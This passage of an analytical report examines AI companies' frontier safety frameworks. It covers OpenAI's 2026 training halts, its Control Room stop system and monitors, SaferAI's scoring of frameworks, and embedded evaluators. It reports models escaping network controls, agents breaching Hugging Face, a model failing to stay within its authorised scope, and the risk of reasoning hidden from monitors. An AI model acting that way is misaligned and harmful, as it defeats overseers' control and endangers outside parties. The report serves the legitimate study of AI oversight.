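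The September halt was broader. OpenAI stopped the affected training run on 20 September and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. Before lifting the halt, OpenAI had to check that it had closed the gap in its network controls and do more red-teaming, according to the terms quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that the halt lasted 11 days. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reported that OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved.

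These terms were clearer than the exit condition for Critical. An engineer could tell what had to be fixed, and a skilled outsider with access could have checked the repair. But OpenAI made and checked the repair itself, and the terms covered only one gap. The extra red-teaming might have found similar gaps, but the terms didn't require OpenAI to show that there were none.

The same month, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model, largely because it was better at staying within scope. A good result for one version is evidently a poor predictor of the next version's result, so each version needs its own test. OpenAI withheld only part of the generation, and published a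 safety report for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October.

The written plan had only partial rows for these decisions. The closest text for the September halt is OpenAI's promise to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. The framework also has a fast track for urgent reports to the Safety Advisory Group. These provide a trigger and a way to speed up the decision, but no branch, since neither requires OpenAI to stop training or sets out what it must show before resuming.

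GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to a case the plan covered. The framework requires High and Critical models to have safeguards against misalignment before release. OpenAI can meet this requirement by showing that the model follows instructions, that monitors would catch misbehaviour, or that the model lacks the access to do harm. GPT-6.1 Astra appears to have failed the first test, but OpenAI could have argued that monitoring made up for it. It held the model back instead, a more cautious decision that the framework allowed but didn't clearly require.

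A capability threshold would not have caught either problem, because a model can be below every threshold and still ignore its restrictions. A frontier safety framework therefore needs at least one row triggered by an observed failure of control. That row could require the company to stop the affected work at once, stop similar work until it knows whether the same failure could happen there, and have someone outside the team confirm the repair.

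### The November reviews and the stop control

In November, OpenAI filled some of these gaps in practice, but not in its framework. In addition to the two safety reviews in its post of 18 November, OpenAI wants stronger evidence of alignment throughout training and accepts that this will slow its releases, IT之家 reported. It has also cut its frontier training environments off from the live internet.

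The reviews add a decision point between research and use by staff, whereas the 2025 plan concentrated on public release. But the July and September incidents both happened during research, before a model would reach either review. For that stage, OpenAI relies on safety cases, which are written arguments that a particular piece of work is safe. It already had one in September, when it assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that its monitors would detect it if the model did. The model did reach the internet, and the monitors detected it.

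On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that tracks research jobs and can stop them. OpenAI's *Control Room* promises that a model will produce no further output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains the steps:

1. A researcher starts a job and gets an identity number for it. If the model will be acting as an agent, the job also needs an approved safety case.
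2. Each time the job asks a model for output, the system running the model checks whether Control Room still authorises that number.
3. If a person or a monitor has ended the job, the system refuses the request.

The 35-second delay comes from stored permissions that take time to expire, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. If Control Room breaks down, the system refuses all requests, just as the brigade is sent to the ford when the patrol's radio is silent.

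CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only once somebody has decided to stop. In September the decision took much longer. OpenAI's monitors flagged the problem within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, Business Today reported. But the automatic stop didn't work, and staff shut down the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI's August rule required them to pause it after 30 minutes if the alert was in the top category and they couldn't show it was false. A faster switch wouldn't have saved much of those two and a half hours if people had still been deciding whether to use it.

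Control Room helps more if the monitor can use the switch itself, and OpenAI's design allows this. OpenAI must then decide how certain the monitor has to be before it stops a job, because a monitor that stops too many will annoy researchers until somebody raises its threshold. OpenAI hasn't published independent test results, how often it has used the system, or how many of those stops were false alarms. That information would be more useful than the 35-second figure for judging whether the system works.

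OpenAI ran one test of the whole chain. It replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitors, which sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents broke out and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is ample warning even for a response as slow as September's. The replay favours the new monitors somewhat, because OpenAI built them after studying that incident.

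### Whether the commitment worked

The argument that the threshold worked rests on several steps OpenAI took against its own commercial interests without a legal order. It announced a possible Critical rating the day after reaching that conclusion, paused work on its most valuable model, and held back its largest training run until it had new requirements in place. It then declared the trigger met, although that drew attention to the danger of a product it was about to sell. InfoCom reported in December that OpenAI said the pause in its most advanced work had hurt it competitively, and that it couldn't know whether other companies had comparable standards. The threshold also gave people inside the company a reason, agreed more than a year earlier, to interrupt a project that many of them must have wanted to finish.

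Others could say that OpenAI rewrote the commitment as it applied it. It had promised to halt until it had a standard, but it continued part of the work while it decided what the standard should be. Eleven days after first saying that the model might be Critical, it said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI itself then judged that it had met the standard, 25 days after that first statement.

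The second account is accurate, but it doesn't make the first one wrong. OpenAI's trigger worked well, and its response was serious but improvised. The August measures were probably better than anything the company could have specified in April 2025, before it had seen agents attack another company. But it had told readers to expect the update before the first Critical model, and it could reasonably have written one in the six months after February. If the next Critical model arrives when OpenAI has less money to spare or a rival close behind, it could improvise a weaker response without breaking any published rule.

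The revised framework was still missing in early December. The safety announcements listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include Control Room and updated principles for how its models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework, and none appears to have followed. In May, OpenAI had called the 2025 text "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Three months after OpenAI released a Critical model, its public rule still requires it to halt until a Critical standard exists. Outsiders have to piece that standard together from blog posts, none of which OpenAI has promised to follow for the next model.

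## How outside reviewers have judged the commitments

An inspector can check another unit's plan by reading it beforehand and marking the gaps, or by joining an exercise to see whether the patrol reports on time. Reading takes little time, and one inspector can do it for every unit, but a brigade with an excellent plan may still reach the ford and find no trackway. Most outside reviewers of AI companies' commitments have worked from the written plans, but since October 2026 a few have started to observe how companies carry them out.

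### Marking the documents

The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria come from an earlier paper, co-written by three of the same researchers, that adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores therefore measure how closely each framework matches SaferAI's idea of a good one, though much of that idea is ordinary practice in other industries.

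The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them (which includes setting thresholds), treating them with safeguards, and governance. For each criterion the researchers chose one of seven marks between 0 and 100 per cent. Zero means the company hadn't mentioned the subject, and 50 means it had a structured approach with important gaps. Commitments worded as "we may" earned less than those worded as "we will". One researcher gave the first marks in three of the groups and another did so for governance, while two more checked all the marks for consistency. The researchers published their reasoning for each of the 780 marks, so a company can dispute a specific judgement.

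The median company scored 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34, followed by OpenAI with 33, G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. Cohere came last with 8.

To estimate how well a company could score using only existing practices, the researchers combined the highest mark any company had earned on each criterion. The combined score was 54 per cent, three times the median. They acknowledge that a practice that works at one company may not work at another, and nobody has tried to run a company on the combined set of practices. Still, most of the companies could improve their documents considerably by copying their rivals.

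AI companies would gain most from copying one another's best practices in governance, where the combined best practice scored 75 per cent and the median company 20. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, so an AI company only has to adopt these roles. There is less to copy in risk analysis, where the combined best practice scored only 39 per cent. This may be because nobody has worked out how to state an acceptable level of risk and show that a model stays below it.

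Companies well behind the leaders wrote some of the best passages. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. The smaller companies may have good ideas, but it is also easier for a company to make bold promises about models it may never build.

Four areas were especially weak:

- Unknown risks: nine companies scored zero for committing to look for dangers outside the familiar categories, and none scored above 10 per cent.
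- Acceptable risk: no company reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and none combined a probability with a severity.
- Loss of control: the median mark for safeguards against a model that works against its developer was 6 per cent.
- Independent checks: seven companies scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail.

The low marks for loss of control look prescient, since most of OpenAI's stoppages in 2026 followed misbehaviour by its models.

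The researchers kept their method fixed so they could score a framework again when a company changed it. Two companies changed theirs during the study, and both scores fell. Google DeepMind had defined one of its thresholds for AI research as a substantial acceleration, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Its next version replaced that figure with "historical rates" and replaced three named internal councils with an unnamed "appropriate governance function". xAI removed specific capability thresholds from its February 2025 draft when it published the final text that August. Between the two versions, it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's hacking thresholds. Although the draft wasn't binding, the removal of thresholds soon after a model exceeded them is a good reason to date every amendment.

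SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which ranked third. The researchers disclose this, and anyone can check G42's scores against the framework's text. Still, a framework written with the evaluators' help was unlikely to score badly.

METR has also compared the frameworks, but it describes their common elements without grading them. Its comparison helps readers match similar promises across companies, but not judge whether those promises would work. METR advises companies on writing these documents, so its staff know the texts well but would be in an awkward position if they graded them.

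### What the marks measure

The approximate figures below come from multiplying out SaferAI's weights and sorting them by the columns of the decision-point table. The remaining 42 points or so go mostly to identifying risks, along with subjects such as monitoring and company culture.

| Column | What Stelling and colleagues mark | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Procedures for deciding whether to go ahead | 1.6 |
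| Owner | Risk owners, committees, advisers, board oversight | 13.1 |
| Trigger | Thresholds and the acceptable level of risk | 13.6 |
| Observer | Thoroughness of tests, outside checks on them, audits | 8.0 |
| Timing | How often the company tests | 1.3 |
| Branch | Safeguards, the standards they must meet, and the promise to halt | 20.6 |
| Exit condition | Only as part of the promise to halt | None of its own |
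| Amendment rule | Nothing | 0 |

The promise to halt development until the safeguards are good enough is worth 3.25 points, and no company earned more than half of them. Anthropic got about 1.6 points for its promise to pause because the researchers marked the May 2025 version. Removing those points to reflect the controversial February 2026 change would put Anthropic roughly level with OpenAI. A full re-marking would change other scores too, but losing one commitment has little effect on a total built from 65 parts.

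Timing counts for even less in the scoring. Anthropic earned full marks for tying its tests to both the calendar and computing power, and OpenAI earned none. No criterion covers how quickly a result must reach the decision owner, or whether a safeguard takes longer to build than the warning allows. A company could earn the marks for describing a safeguard in detail even if it would take two years to build and the company would have only six months' warning.

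Rehearsal counts mainly towards a criterion on emergency procedures, which is worth 1.6 points. Nvidia earned the highest mark on it, 75 per cent, for promising regular safety drills, although its total score was only 16. Companies also earn marks for testing whether their safeguards hold. No criterion covers who checks that a paused company may restart, or who gives the order.

A plan that wouldn't work can also get a high mark. G42 earned 90 per cent for attaching a clear security standard to each of its thresholds. Under one standard, state-sponsored thieves, among others, should be "highly unlikely" to obtain the model's weights. G42 deserved the mark for clarity, but if it took that promise literally, it might have to stop work at that threshold for years, given RAND's verdict on keeping out the best state hackers.

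Meta earned 75 per cent, the best mark in the study, for how it adds newly discovered risks to its framework. The same process gave Meta a way out of a pause without making the model safer. Reviewers who mark one criterion at a time can easily credit the process and miss this loophole. Stelling and colleagues did criticise the process, but on the separate ground that Meta would start it only once a model could carry out a whole threat scenario.

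OpenAI shared the top mark for promising to halt, 50 per cent, for the instruction that it interpreted loosely in August 2026. The researchers had noticed that its framework described security for High models in detail but didn't define it for Critical models, and they gave it only 10 per cent for stating its security standards. They had found the gap well before OpenAI needed the missing standard. But this low mark was one of 65, and the framework came second overall. A reader would have learned more about OpenAI's readiness for a Critical model from that mark than from the ranking.

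Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they mark only whether a company has described a process, and that they would need internal documents and test data to judge whether the process is any good. A company with strong private practices and a thin document will score too low, and one that writes a good document but doesn't follow it will score too high. Their example of the second problem is xAI, which released Grok 4 without the safety report it had said it would publish.

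Companies also have reasons to write less precise commitments. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. Precise promises now carry legal risk too, because the exact wording that reviewers reward also makes a breach easier to prove, and SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million for each breach. The researchers accept that flexible wording may suit a document whose main purpose is to help a company learn. It suits outsiders much less, because they can't hold a company to a phrase like "as appropriate".

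The scores are also becoming outdated. At least five of the twelve companies, including Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, have published newer versions of their commitments than the ones the researchers scored.

### Marking what companies have done

Another group of researchers looked for evidence that companies had kept eight promises they made to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple the following year. Most of the promises were standing duties, such as testing models for dangers, guarding the weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws, rather than if-then commitments. But they offer a test of whether AI companies do what they publicly say they will.

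Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on them. They searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only where they found enough evidence. Two of them scored every company on every indicator separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the scores, and the whole team discussed the rest. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent.

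The companies scored worst on security for model weights, which many "then" clauses depend on. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The researchers give the average as 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their results, but only the lower figure can be right. The sixteen companies could earn 48 points in total across the three security indicators. The other five companies earned no more than two points each, so the total was at most ten points, or 21 per cent.

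The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), cites these results as showing that companies had "inconsistently fulfilled" earlier voluntary commitments. The companies did best at labelling AI-generated content and worst at securing model weights. Both findings need some care. The average score for labelling was 92 per cent, but companies that don't make audio or images got the points for those automatically. The eight that do averaged 84 per cent, still the highest for any commitment.

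A zero for security means that the researchers found no public evidence of it. The companies hadn't promised to publish any, and a detailed account of their security measures could help an attacker. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that for each security indicator, at least one company had met it with a public statement. The others could presumably reveal as much without much danger. In 2024, a journalist from MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories how they had kept their promises, and six replied. She found progress on testing, watermarking and safety research, and less on sharing information and reporting.

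The researchers also couldn't tell whether a company had changed its behaviour because of a promise or would have done the same anyway. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, saying what they did about each part. Anthropic's public archive of its Roadmap goals comes close to this.

Eight companies appear in both studies:

| Company | White House promises: Wang and colleagues | Framework text: Stelling and colleagues |
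|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google (DeepMind for the framework) | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The percentages aren't comparable, since a yes-or-no point is easier to earn than a full mark from SaferAI. The rankings are similar, though, and companies that publish a lot do well on both. One likely reason is that both groups could reward only what companies had written down.

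Broader scorecards can rank the companies differently. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, publishes an AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues, citing the winter 2025 edition, say it covers 33 indicators in six areas, and that the frameworks are only a part of it. The Index ranks Google DeepMind above Meta, as does AI Lab Watch, an independent scorecard that gave them 20 and 5 per cent. SaferAI put Meta a point ahead because Meta had described its threats more fully and used fewer hedges. The Index and AI Lab Watch also count work such as safety research and reports on individual models. Someone choosing which company to trust would probably want the broader measure, but a company could rank high on it for good research despite having a poor plan for stopping.

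The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the widest expert support of these reviews and makes the least specific judgements. Bengio and colleagues wrote it with guidance from more than 100 experts, including people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. They had full discretion over the content, but their task was to summarise research for governments, so they did not rank companies or recommend policies. Eight of the twelve companies with frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, reviewed drafts.

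The November 2025 update is more critical of the frameworks. In it, Bengio and colleagues observed that companies lacked clear methods for deciding how much risk was acceptable, and often didn't connect a capability to the harm it might cause. A company's real threshold was therefore visible only in its actions, such as restricting or delaying a model. They also cited research showing that even leading companies often had no system for connecting real incidents to their safety documents. OpenAI fits this description, since by December 2026 it still hadn't updated its framework to account for the Hugging Face attack.

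These reviews agree partly because some of the same people worked on them. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, the second author of the scoring study, led a chapter of the 2026 report and worked on the 2025 update. Rishi Bommasani, one of the four researchers who studied the White House promises, was in the 2026 report's writing group. Such overlap is normal in a small field and doesn't make the findings wrong, but it makes the four reviews weaker evidence than four reviews by separate teams would be.

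### Reviewers inside the companies

All these reviewers worked from outside the companies. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, independent researchers who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. The six companies that signed the White House accord later that month also agreed to use external auditors.

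Anthropic's first named evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm, through its AI business Faculty. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic would pay for the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic admitted that nobody had settled the standards for access, reporting or funding, and said it was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

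On 15 October, Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement with METR, which has no such business to protect. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access:

1. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report on these terms.
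2. At the middle level, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
3. At the highest level, where METR is so far the only evaluator, they also get access close to an employee's.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has published its terms. Those terms differ in important ways from METR's at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz's account of the agreements, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

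| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | What each evaluation needs, such as training data, monitoring systems and unreleased models |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI judges the evaluation doesn't need |
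| Publication | Its own assessments, which Anthropic can't veto | Two reports |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo can publish what it learns only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

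Both evaluators may explain publicly how redactions limit their reports. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something that an employee told Apollo, Apollo can also disclose the refusal.

Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued the terms fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He noted that OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled the White House accord but didn't mention the September pledge, and he hoped the pilot would lead to something stronger. He later extended the complaint to both companies. He thought the promise had "not entirely survived contact with reality", because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide.

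The complaint is stronger against OpenAI. Anthropic has withheld some subjects but otherwise given METR about as much access as its own staff who do similar work. OpenAI tailors access to the question being studied, so an evaluator will have trouble finding a problem that nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI's own monitoring had a similar blind spot in July.

The companies' main defence is that they must protect trade secrets. Reuters reported that, for this reason, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open during the talks. The worry is plausible, because METR now works inside two direct competitors, and a careless sentence in a report could show one of them how the other had solved a problem. But the secrets can also be relevant to the risk. A company might, for example, design a model that does more of its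 reasoning without writing it down, which would weaken any monitor that reads the written steps. An evaluator who isn't allowed to see the architecture might have to take the company's word that it hadn't done this.

METR set out its own conditions the day before Anthropic's announcement: private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about access limits and redactions. Anthropic's published terms meet the openness condition fairly well. At least in the press accounts, they don't guarantee private interviews or set a publication deadline. A report on a model's dangers loses much of its value if it comes out after the company has trained the model's successor.

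Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison overstates the evaluators' power. Bank inspectors work for an authority that can order the bank to change, and the bank can't choose or dismiss them. METR can publish its conclusions, which may be embarrassing enough to force a change, but Anthropic chose it and the arrangement is voluntary. That is a good reason for Amodei's proposal to put embedded evaluators into law.

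Even under the present terms, embedded evaluators could fill in cells of the decision-point table that can't be filled from documents alone. Apollo will examine four claims: that OpenAI's training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it when used inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims address the area where SaferAI gave some of its lowest marks, but they don't cover how quickly OpenAI's leaders would act on bad news.

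That would be fairly easy to test. With management's permission, an evaluator could pick a harmless training job, send its supervisors a realistic, unannounced alert, and time how long they took to decide to stop it. That decision was the slow part in September.
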